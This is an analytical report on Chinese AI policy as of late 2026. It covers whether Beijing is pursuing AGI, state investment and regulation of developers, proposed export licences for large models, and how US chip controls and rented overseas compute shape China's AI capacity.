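In his most recent major speech on AI, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi asked how people can get along with thinking machines and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Yicai's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026). The discussion in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* took this to mean that Xi sees AI as a normal technology, much like the internet, which a country should spread widely and secure well. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) read the speech as rejecting superintelligence, AI that trains itself until it is beyond human control. Xi's question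 suggests that he has at least considered AI as more than better factory software, but a conference speech written for foreign guests is weak evidence either way.

### Where the money went

The national AI fund has spread its known investments over about 16 companies, including makers of video models. If Beijing expected AGI soon, it would probably spend on very large computing clusters for a few chosen laboratories instead. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost 19 million yuan in China this autumn. At that price, the whole fund of 60 billion yuan would buy about 25,000 chips, before paying for buildings and electricity. American companies have been building clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

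Earlier spending was even smaller. According to the sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate, the government's main AI research programme after the 2017 plan received about $300 million (2.1 billion yuan), divided among dozens of small projects. In the new five-year plan, the government promises only feasibility studies for very large clusters.

The largest sums have gone into chips, through the Big Fund. This spending fits both accounts, because a government racing to AGI would need its own chips, and so would one that wanted to protect its car and phone makers from American sanctions.

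The government's limits on foreign chips are evidence against a sprint to AGI. In 2025 it told ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies not to buy Nvidia chips, citing security concerns, the United States Studies Centre reports. When Washington later allowed sales of the powerful H200, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chip makers, according to Brookings. If officials thought the next two or three years would decide everything, they would have a strong reason to let Chinese laboratories buy every chip on offer. Instead, they accepted slower progress now for more independence later. The restrictions are not total, and Arcesati expects officials to allow some foreign chips for the most advanced work. The limits are still consistent with pursuing AGI over ten or fifteen years, since relying on a rival's chips for that long would be a serious weakness.

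Jamestown's case has somewhat more support from 2026, when state-linked investors bought into DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose founders both say that AGI is their goal. Whatever the investors' reasons, the state is now helping to fund work toward AGI, which its own plans barely mention.

### What the company heads want

Liang Wenfeng has said of DeepSeek that "our destination is AGI". Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, speaks of research on superintelligence. Eddie Wu of Alibaba said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the final goal was artificial superintelligence. Baidu's Robin Li, however, has said that the most powerful AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there.

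Jamestown treats Wu's statement as a sign that the Party and the state now see AGI as attainable and necessary. That is a lot to infer from one businessman's words. Wu runs a listed company that sells computing power, and a belief in AGI helps to justify its heavy spending. His own argument was commercial. He reasoned that wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so an AI able to do most human work would create the world's largest industry.

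Many officials would see the same prospect as a threat to jobs. The government's aims differ from the companies' here, but Liang and Wu can pursue their goals even if the government does not share them. The 2017 plan left the choice of technology largely to companies. According to Murphy, the new five-year plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach, even on state-funded projects. Because the internet companies pay for so much of the computing power, their leaders' beliefs probably affect how hard China competes for AGI more than half a sentence in a five-year plan does.

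### The government's other priorities

Recent official texts emphasize self-reliance more consistently than AGI. Xi wants a system of Chinese chips and software that foreign governments cannot cut off, and the five-year plan repeats this goal. In early 2026, Beijing was planning up to 500 billion yuan of chip subsidies on top of the Big Fund, according to a Bloomberg report that Arcesati cites. The full amount would be more than eight times the size of the national AI fund.

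Industrial upgrading is the main reason for AI Plus. Arcesati notes that Xi does not want China to give up steel, chemicals and mining as it moves into robots and chips. AI is supposed to make the old industries productive enough to keep. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* includes the goal of choosing 1,000 enterprises as examples for others to copy. The government also hopes that AI phones, robots and digital assistants will get people to spend more. It admits in the five-year plan that demand is weak while factories produce plenty.

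But the government also wants to protect jobs, so AI that only assists workers suits it far better than AI that can do everything they do. Chatham House estimates that some 320 million people in China do gig work without employment protection or social insurance. The State Council wants companies to use AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, and to steer innovation towards fields that create jobs. It also wants officials to use AI to assess the risk of unemployment. These policies don't cover cases where the most profitable use of a model is to replace a call centre.

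Political control limits every other aim. The State Council wants AI to help police anticipate trouble and censors identify and respond to online content. In November 2025 Xi told the Politburo to strengthen long-term control of the internet, according to Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025). CSET's translators concluded that he sees AI more as a help to the Party's control than as a threat. Chatham House argues that when Chinese leaders speak of human control over AI, they effectively mean control by Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration, whose rules already affect what companies can release.

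Writing after the April 2025 session, Costigan argued that officials seem quietly willing to accept AGI as long as it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms. She disagrees with the view that the Party would never allow AGI because it could not control it. The Party faced a similar risk with the internet. Many foreigners expected the internet to weaken the Party, but the Party let it spread and built a system of censorship around it.

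Foreign influence is a newer aim. In July 2026, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, all of which Chatham House counts as part of the Global South. Xi promised to help poorer countries build their AI abilities. Free, open-weight models make that offer more attractive, which gives Beijing a reason to support good models whether or not it believes in AGI.

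### What would settle the dispute

An official statement that defined 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) as AI equal to humans and gave a date for reaching it would be a real change. So would including the term in the annual work report, which the government presents each March and which covers the work it expects to do that year. Another strong Chinese model would not settle whether the government is pursuing human-level AI, since companies want to build strong models anyway. Nor would more spending on chip factories, or more mentions of AGI in official papers unless the wording became more exact.

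The clearest evidence would be a concentration of computing power. ChinaTalk's sceptic noted that China added an estimated one million AI chips or more in 2024 but scattered them across small data centres, many of them underused. If the feasibility studies in the five-year plan led to a cluster of several hundred thousand chips, and the government reserved it for one or two laboratories to train general models, that would be strong evidence against the adoption account. If the cluster's chips were instead rented to hospitals, car makers and small companies, that would fit AI Plus. A secret project would be harder to spot, but one on that scale would still need chips, electricity and well-known researchers, which are hard to hide.

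Choices between competing aims would also help show what the government wants most. If it let a few developers import large numbers of American chips at the expense of Huawei's sales, that would suggest frontier capability had become more urgent than self-reliance. If it kept limiting imports while Chinese models fell behind, that would suggest the opposite.

The government could also take a powerful new model for its own use and let the developer release only a weaker version. That would suggest it sees frontier capability as a strategic asset, though fear of cyberattacks could also lead it to take this step. In July 2026, three of ChinaTalk's writers put the chance of this happening at 15%.

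## How do government priorities change what the companies do?

China's government owns little of the country's model developers, but it decides which chatbots companies may release to the public, can block foreign companies from buying developers, and since October 2026 has required some developers to register before publishing a model. These powers have changed where companies are incorporated, what their chatbots will discuss, and what they report to ministries. They have had much less visible effect on how fast the companies work or which models they try to build.

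### Permission to launch

The Cyberspace Administration must approve a chatbot and the model behind it before a company can offer the chatbot to the Chinese public. After the launch, the regulator polices data leaving China and can order a company to withdraw a product without going to court (Stan 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*).

The review has delayed developers to some extent. Baidu waited five months for approval of Ernie Bot in 2023, but the regulator approved the first eleven models within weeks of finishing its rules. Chinese laboratories now publish capable open-weight models every few months, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Publishing a model is a separate step from opening a chatbot, but the same companies do both with the same models, so a slow review would probably have delayed both.

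The review has had more effect on content. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes China's rules for chatbots hosted in the country as unusually well developed on political censorship and monitoring. It adds that developers build some political discipline into the models' parameters. Someone in Brazil who downloads a Chinese model therefore gets part of the political training done for the Chinese market.

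Anyone who runs a downloaded model on private machines escapes the controls on hosted chatbots. Webster thinks officials can tolerate this. The most capable models need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, and a dissident who wanted to reach a large audience would still have to use Chinese platforms, which check users' identities.

### Who may own a developer

Many Chinese start-ups have taken foreign money through a holding company that their founders register abroad. Foreign investors buy shares in that company, which controls the Chinese business through shareholdings or contracts. The arrangement suits American funds and makes it easier to list on a foreign stock exchange. It also lets a foreign buyer gain control of a Chinese developer by buying the holding company.

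Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, had already moved to Singapore when Meta signed a deal to buy it in December 2025. China's Ministry of Commerce still reviewed the purchase, the NDRC then led a security review, and the deal was undone, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The commerce ministry has since turned to a more direct tool, its list of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. Beijing added algorithms to the list in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American business, according to The Straits Times in *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies. Since that day, a company has had to register before a foreign party becomes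 the owner or actual controller of any of them. ChinaTalk expects that once the new list takes effect, a deal like Meta's will need an export licence, wherever the company has its registered office.

The effect on ordinary investors is less clear. A fund that buys 5% of a start-up does not normally control it, but The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) treats minority investments as an open question.

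Moonshot overhauled its corporate structure to comply with new rules from Chinese regulators. It had been built around an overseas holding company, and it dismantled that structure before filing for its Hong Kong listing, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. The overhaul complicated the listing but did not deter investors, who raised Moonshot's valuation more than tenfold in about nine months.

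For American investors, the Chinese restrictions partly overlap with an existing American ban. The US Treasury already bans American investment in Chinese models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The largest Chinese models have used about twice that, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that ChinaTalk cites. The Chinese restrictions matter more to investors from other countries and to foreign companies that want to buy a developer outright.

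### The state as a customer

Ministries, hospitals and state-owned companies buy AI services, and AI Plus gives them a reason to buy more. A large customer can influence a developer without owning a stake in it. For example, if a state hospital wants a model that runs on its own computers and handles medical records, a developer that wants the contract has to assign engineers to that work.

The phone companies link the state's purchases with its investments, since China Mobile buys from many of the companies it invests in. Public bodies may also already use the start-ups' chatbots. In September 2026, officials feared that DeepSeek and Moonshot had let sensitive military and policing information reach the United States, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* (2026). That fear makes little sense unless soldiers, police officers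 or their suppliers were typing such information into the chatbots.

State demand doesn't seem to have driven the fastest growth in sales. Moonshot's recurring revenue more than tripled between June and early October 2026, after its Kimi K3 model attracted users around the world. Some of those customers may be Chinese public bodies, but orders from ministries rarely grow that quickly. State contracts probably influence companies that sell installed systems to institutions more than those that sell subscriptions.

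### Access to stock markets

A government that can delay a listing has power over the company and the investors waiting to sell. Buy-back clauses like Kling's increase that power, because investors could probably demand their money back if officials blocked the listing.

Companies also have to reorganize their ownership when they list, as Moonshot did. DeepSeek's choice to list in Shanghai rather than Hong Kong suits a government wary of foreign owners, but no public evidence shows whether officials asked for it.

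StepFun's is the clearest case of a blocked listing. The corruption inquiry into Shanghai's party chief blocked it, and delayed StepFun's plans more than any AI policy is known to have done. The inquiry also frightens companies, but it gives them no reason to change what they build, because StepFun cannot restore its listing by building a different model.

### Open-weight models

Xi Jinping endorsed open models in a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, calling on countries to "encourage open source and openness". China's premier, Li Qiang, repeated the message in November, telling the World Internet Conference that open source would help countries share the benefits of AI, and ministers from 20 countries agreed there to cooperate more closely on it, according to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*.

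Webster warns against treating Xi's sentence as unconditional support. Xi next spoke about keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended the speech by asking for better safeguards against losing control of it. The phrase about openness also dates from the State Council's 2017 AI plan, before anyone was publishing large language models. Webster concludes that the government wants both open models and control, and has not decided how to balance them.

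Officials were discussing limits even before the speech. Early that month, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about curbing foreign access to their best models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* reports that two of Reuters' sources said the talks covered open as well as closed models, and that any limits might apply only to future ones. By September the NDRC had tied open-source sharing to systems for checking compliance, according to Homeland Security Newswire, and China's standards body had started drafting rules for how developers release open models and others reuse them.

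The October proposal turned these discussions into a draft rule. It would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its parameters and source code, if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- the developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

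No Chinese model had met the training condition by 20 October, and the largest fell short by a factor of about five. Four models, from Moonshot, Baidu and Alibaba, had at least two trillion parameters. The top-ten condition covers far more models, because ranking bodies use different tests and a model needs to do well on only one measure. The conditions also cover models trained on ordinary data. In *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the law firm Akin lists models that meet the conditions separately from "important data", a legal category of information that could harm national security if it leaked. The Straits Times, however, describes the conditions as applying to models trained on important data.

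The ministry softened the proposal with exceptions for the ways Chinese developers usually reach foreign customers:

| What a developer does abroad with a covered model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access from China through an app, a website or a connection to customers' software | No licence needed |
| Publishes the parameters for anyone to download | Automatic licence |
| Installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
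| Installs the model on someone else's servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

The last row could matter to Zhipu, which offers its models through American cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services. Models already in the public domain are exempt, so officials would not try to recall Kimi K3. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish their next models before the rule becomes final.

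Only the registration requirement is in force. Companies could comment on the proposed controls until 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as a proposal on 3 December. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list in which the ministry had required registration while still taking comments. It thinks officials want better data before deciding what should require a licence.

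Early cases suggest the ministry is allowing companies to release open models. Within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, published models and licensed them for use abroad, according to a state media account in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Neither company had a model on ChinaTalk's list of models with more than two trillion parameters, so they probably registered because of the top-ten condition, or to be safe. The day after the state media account appeared, MiniMax's shares rose by nearly 17% and Zhipu's by more than 8%, 聯合新聞網 reports. On 5 November Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

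State media had a reason to publicise smooth approvals. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) accused foreign media of sensationalising the controls and said most AI technologies would stay free to export. But the shares of two listed companies and the continued releases suggest that approvals did go smoothly. The ministry also told reporters, in answers reprinted by IT之家, that it had consulted the main companies before publishing the draft.

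In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were less able to help with cyberattacks. The October draft would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, so a developer that publishes such a model might break the law. The companies had other reasons to be careful, since hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Zhipu carried out security reviews before it published a model in August, two months before the draft.

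Alibaba also kept the parameters of its latest flagship Qwen model to itself. It had already withheld a top model by April 2026, apparently for business reasons, so the draft may not be the reason this time. Alibaba rents out computing power and benefits directly when customers use its best model on its own servers. Start-ups gain more from giving models away, because free downloads bring them attention, investors and job applicants, and because they lack the chips to serve every user themselves. So far, these commercial differences explain better than government policy which companies publish their models.

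The registration system still formalises the government's power to block a model's release. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, copies spread and nobody can recall them, so officials have to act before the release. They now know about covered releases in advance, and could end automatic licensing if a future model worried them.

### The data-security investigation

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused seven Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic said that when customers typed questions into a Chinese chatbot, the developer secretly passed them to Claude and trained on the answers. In making this accusation, Anthropic also told Beijing that Chinese users' conversations, some of them sensitive, were reaching an American company.

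Anthropic counted about 190 million exchanges with Claude. It counted almost 300,000 requests that Moonshot sent through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. That is about five or six requests per account per day, which would look like ordinary use if Anthropic examined each account separately.

The Cyberspace Administration summoned all seven companies, then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot. It sent officials to their offices to question senior executives and staff, The Standard reports. Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million of the exchanges, about four-fifths of the total, but a reporter on the original story said the regulator chose the two start-ups because of the examples Anthropic had given. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* links the investigation to the allegation that the two companies had sent sensitive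 user data to Claude. The regulator therefore seems to be enforcing China's data rules, and there is no sign that it objects to distillation itself.

The regulator had not decided on a penalty when the investigation became public on 22 September, and it is not known to have announced one by early December. The companies went ahead with their plans. DeepSeek closed its second funding round at the end of October, and Moonshot published a new model in November.

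State-linked investors would hardly have supplied over a quarter of that round if they expected the regulator to close DeepSeek. The investigation may still have had less visible effects, such as stopping the two companies from sending customers' questions abroad. That would have cut off a cheap source of training data, which could harm their models more than any of the other interventions.

### Coordination by shareholding

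Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks the government's investments and regulations are part of one strategy. In *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* (2026), she compares the state to the owner of a large digital platform, saying that the state attracts companies with subsidies, regulates how they deal with one another, and then makes it hard for them to leave.

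Zhang compares the state's shareholdings to those of Alibaba, which bought stakes in Moonshot and other start-ups partly with cloud credits and so tied them to its own computers. She argues that by buying into DeepSeek, the national AI fund can bring the company's products into line with the rest of China's AI industry. If DeepSeek adapts its models to Huawei's chips, the many developers who use those models have a reason to buy Huawei's chips too. Her argument fits the fact that the fund's money came from the Big Fund for chips.

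Later events have supported Zhang's point about leaving. She wrote in June 2026, after the Manus deal, and four months later the ministry proposed licences for exporting large models. Her argument about shares is weaker, because DeepSeek had adapted its V4 models, released in April, to run on Huawei's chips before the fund bought its first shares in June. The purchase can't have caused that work, though it may have been a reward for it. American export controls also gave DeepSeek its own reason to use Huawei's chips, by limiting its access to Nvidia's.

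The comparison with Alibaba is also weak because Alibaba took more than a third of Moonshot, while the national AI fund owns less than half a per cent of DeepSeek. No known condition requires DeepSeek to use particular chips. China Mobile and China Telecom are better placed to coordinate the industry, because they can offer DeepSeek both compute and customers, but they have no votes in the company. If DeepSeek lists, its prospectus would have to describe any important agreements with its shareholders, which could reveal conditions that aren't yet public.

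The opposing view is that the state followed the companies' lead, and DeepSeek is the strongest case for it. The company made its reputation with the R1 model in January 2025, using its hedge fund's money, 17 months before the national AI fund invested. Webster thinks R1 probably surprised many Chinese officials, who had believed the country was further behind. DeepSeek had also been publishing open-weight models since 2023, for its own reasons, well before Xi made openness a theme of his 2026 speech.

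DeepSeek is unusual, however. Zhipu and StepFun both had state investors by the end of 2024, before R1 came out. The order of events was also different for regulation. The government wrote its rules for chatbots within months of the first Chinese launches in 2023, and every developer that wanted Chinese customers, including DeepSeek, had to accept them.

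## Are Chinese labs limited by money or by chips?

The largest Chinese developers can now raise money faster than they can turn it into computing power. DeepSeek closed a 105.5 billion yuan funding round at the end of October 2026, but by mid-November it was limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read, to free computing power for training. American export controls are the main cause of the chip shortage, and Beijing adds to it by limiting imports of foreign chips that Washington would allow. Smaller developers also run short of money, because scarce chips are expensive.

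### What the export controls cover

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods to certain customers. The US Commerce Department first restricted sales of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chip-making equipment to China on 7 October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau, which is part of the department, writes and enforces these rules, which also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, including those that TSMC of Taiwan makes for Nvidia.

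Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which it could still sell in China. The bureau's October 2023 rule extended the controls to the H800. In December 2024 the bureau also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor, and more chip-making equipment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). That step mattered most to Chinese chip makers such as Huawei, which need the memory for their own AI chips. In 2025 Washington also required a licence for the H20, an even weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China.

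The bureau then loosened its policy on one chip, the H200, a stronger relative of the H100. Since January 2026 it has reviewed applications to sell the H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap Nvidia's shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what it ships to customers in the United States, so the cap stops growing once American customers move on to newer chips.

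### Renting chips abroad

The controls left one large gap. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly cover renting. ByteDance therefore needed a licence to put Nvidia chips in its own data centre in Malaysia, while a Malaysian company could apparently buy the same chips and rent them to ByteDance without one. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

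The bureau closed the gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which it made public on 16 November. News reports date the rule to the 15th, 16th or 19th, but under its text it took effect when it was published in the Federal Register on 19 November. A data centre already serving Chinese companies has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from that date, to obtain a licence. Without one by then, it may "face future export restrictions", which the bureau has not specified.

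Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will give Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s.

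That is a small cluster. Training one of the leading models of 2023 on 750 H100s would take nearly 13 months, and frontier models now need far more computation. The threshold also applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's chips across several connected buildings.

Exporters also need a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned and the exporter reports the shipments. A third part of the rule affects chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad. Foundries such as TSMC must presume that an advanced chip is meant for a data centre, and the bureau has removed some of the ways to show otherwise when the designer is Chinese.

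The bureau says that its older rules already prohibited the rentals, but lawyers find this hard to accept. The bureau had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the customer receives no chip, software or technology. It had also supported a bill in Congress that would give it power over remote access, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. A data-centre operator could use both facts in court.

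The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks the next video on TikTok. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites used by Chinese tenants in Johor, Malaysia, earns 69% of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Chips that rank videos can also train language models, and an inspector would have difficulty telling which job a chip had been doing. The rule doesn't currently cover data centres in the United States either, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia.

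Even so, suppliers reacted within days. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cites press reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries and that banks suspended loans for related projects. TSMC and Samsung began holding back some chips designed by ByteDance and Baidu. These companies may resume shipments once they understand the rule, and enforcement depends on the Commerce Department, which had been slow to act before. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the bureau to issue the rule.

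### How much compute China has

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that rented overseas capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. ChinaTalk's estimate fell from more than a third in April to a fifth in November 2026, but it built a new model in between, so the drop does not mean that Chinese companies were renting less.

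Rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute, but they matter more for training than other chips because they sit in large clusters. ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as useful for frontier training, and rented chips provide a third of that compute, equal to about 1.2 million H100s. Anthropic alone was using roughly that much at the end of 2025. These shares imply that China has about 3.6 million H100 equivalents in large clusters and 6 million altogether, though ChinaTalk warns that its figures are illustrative.

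It also modelled how long the rule would delay China's growth in frontier compute. Every 10% of rented capacity that the rule stops adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028, so the six-month delay in the article's title would require stopping somewhat more than half of that capacity. Model quality would probably be delayed less than compute, because Chinese developers can learn from published American work or train on the outputs of American models.

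Smuggled chips are harder to count. SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total reached China despite the controls. If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million chips. The public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times as much as the servers Taiwan reports exporting to China, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records their first destination. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 (2.5–3.2 million yuan) each, far more than an ordinary server costs.

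Such prices are good evidence that many of the servers held AI chips. But the statistics don't identify the chips, and some may have been licensed H200s. Nanos and colleagues estimate the value visible in the trade data at about $11 billion (77 billion yuan) in 2026.

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs in the latest models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant that they had been developed on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200 and banned from export to China. The labs could have rented the chips legally under the rules at the time, or bought smuggled ones.

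### Why Beijing turns Nvidia away

Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia chips, meant to protect Huawei and other Chinese chip makers, have made the shortage worse. When Alibaba buys Nvidia chips, Chinese suppliers lose revenue, and Alibaba's engineers spend their time on Nvidia's software instead of fixing faults in Huawei's. Officials also fear that Washington could cut off supplies again, as it did with the H800 and the H20.

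Renting abroad suited this policy because Chinese developers could train on Nvidia chips in Malaysia while Huawei kept the market at home. The American rule closed a route that Beijing had left open, so Chinese developers had fewer alternatives than if they could have imported the H200 freely.

The government tries to compensate by making better use of the chips already in China. The new five-year plan calls for a national computing network that would send work to data centres with idle chips. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, sees this as a response to export controls. She argues that the state can do little more to speed up chip research, but it can reduce waste. Local governments built many data centres to meet official targets, with little regard for demand or power supply. Small private installations also leave more chips idle than cloud services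 do, and only about 28% of Chinese organisations' computing runs in the cloud, compared with about 60% in the United States.

The network could help answer users' questions, because data centres in Gansu and Guizhou can handle separate conversations. It is much less useful for training a frontier model, because the chips in a training run exchange results many times a minute and links between distant cities are too slow for the usual methods. ChinaTalk's estimates imply a total of 6 million H100 equivalents, and the network could make better use of the 2.4 million that are outside large clusters.

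Some cities also issue compute vouchers, which pay part of a small company's bill for rented computing. Vouchers can keep a start-up in business, but they don't increase the supply of chips. When every chip is already in use, vouchers help some customers outbid others, which raises prices and passes part of the subsidy to data-centre owners. The five-year plan also supports renting out compute, government purchases of computing services and building data centres near clean power.

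Cheap electricity helps, but only a little. An H100 that draws 1.5 kilowatts all year uses about 13,000 kilowatt-hours, which cost 6,600 yuan at 0.5 yuan each. The chip itself costs about 210,000 yuan. Halving the electricity price would save about 16,000 yuan over five years, or 8% of the price of the chip. The saving is larger for Chinese chips that need more power for the same work, so cheap power makes Huawei's products more competitive.

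China has no general shortage of electricity. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University notes in the same DigiChina forum that the country added 315 gigawatts of solar capacity in the most recent year. If those panels average 15% of their rated output, they produce about 47 gigawatts, not far below the 56 gigawatts that ChinaTalk expects American data centres to have in total by the end of 2026.

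### What Chinese chips can do

Chinese chips are already good enough to run models for users, because each request needs only a small group of chips and a fault affects few customers. DeepSeek's V4 models, for example, run on Huawei's chips. In August, Alibaba began offering servers with its own M890 chips that can run models of more than two trillion parameters, according to 饶, and it plans to start selling a successor, the V900, in early 2027.

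Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work in sync for weeks, and a single failure or slow connection can delay the rest. Most Chinese engineers also use CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and would have to rewrite and test much of their code to switch to Huawei's. DeepSeek is making that switch for its next flagship model, V5, which it plans to train mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 and release in 2027. Other large Chinese companies still rely on CUDA for most training.

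DeepSeek's V5 will be the best test so far of whether Chinese chips can support frontier training. If it performs as well as models trained on Nvidia chips, the quality of Chinese hardware will matter less than the quantity. But DeepSeek is unusually well placed to succeed, with some of China's best engineers and enough money to absorb a failed run, so its success would not mean that a lab like StepFun could soon do the same.

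Huawei plans to make around 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far below demand, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Controls on chip-making equipment limit output, and by the report's account China is at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips. Huawei plans two new AI chips for 2027, but they will still trail Nvidia's best, based on the companies' published specifications.

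Huawei has put many of its chips into a data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the site has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American one, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Because this compares single sites, it is a better guide to the largest possible training run than to each country's total computing power.

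The figures below give the main quantities in H100 equivalents. An H200 counts as one H100 because it has the same processing speed and differs mainly in memory. The Huawei figure assumes that Huawei's latest chip does half the work of an H100, which roughly matches the company's specifications.

| Quantity | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Threshold in the November 2026 rule | 750 |
| Huawei's planned 2026 output of its latest chip | about 375,000 |
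| Restricted Nvidia chips in China (Nanos and colleagues) | 1 million or more |
| H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba asked to install in South-East Asia | 1.12 million |
| Chinese companies' rented capacity abroad (ChinaTalk) | about 1.2 million |

If the rule stopped all renting, Huawei would need more than three years at its 2026 output to replace the lost capacity. Production will probably grow, but demand is growing too.

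### The case that scarcity helped

Many people credit the export controls with making Chinese laboratories more efficient. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, and its engineers found ways around the chip's slow connections. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to test the wider claim. It examines programmers' activity on GitHub, a site where developers share code, around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip factories, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

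They counted forks, which are copies developers make of someone else's project to work on it. After the events, the average language-model project gained 0.143 more forks a week from China and 0.012 more from the United States, a difference of 0.131, or about one fork every eight weeks.

The method has a serious weakness because the researchers guessed each developer's country from the time of day. They assigned every fork made before 18:00 to China and every later one to the United States. GitHub's public records use universal time, so the "Chinese" hours also include the whole working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York.

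Timing is another problem. The study looks at the five weeks around each event, and Chinese companies released important open models in two of those periods, Yi-34B in November 2023 and DeepSeek V3 on 26 December 2024. Chinese developers would have copied code for those models whether or not Washington had changed its rules. The study compares language-model projects with other software to remove general trends, but this does not remove the effect of a popular new model.

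Jin and colleagues also counted research papers on six ways of saving compute, such as shrinking a finished model or training with less memory. They found that China's output rose relative to America's after the third quarter of 2022. But China was publishing more AI papers of every kind, so a rise in efficiency's share of all Chinese AI papers would have been better evidence. Both measures reflect interest in efficiency, but neither shows how much compute a Chinese model needs to reach a given level of performance.

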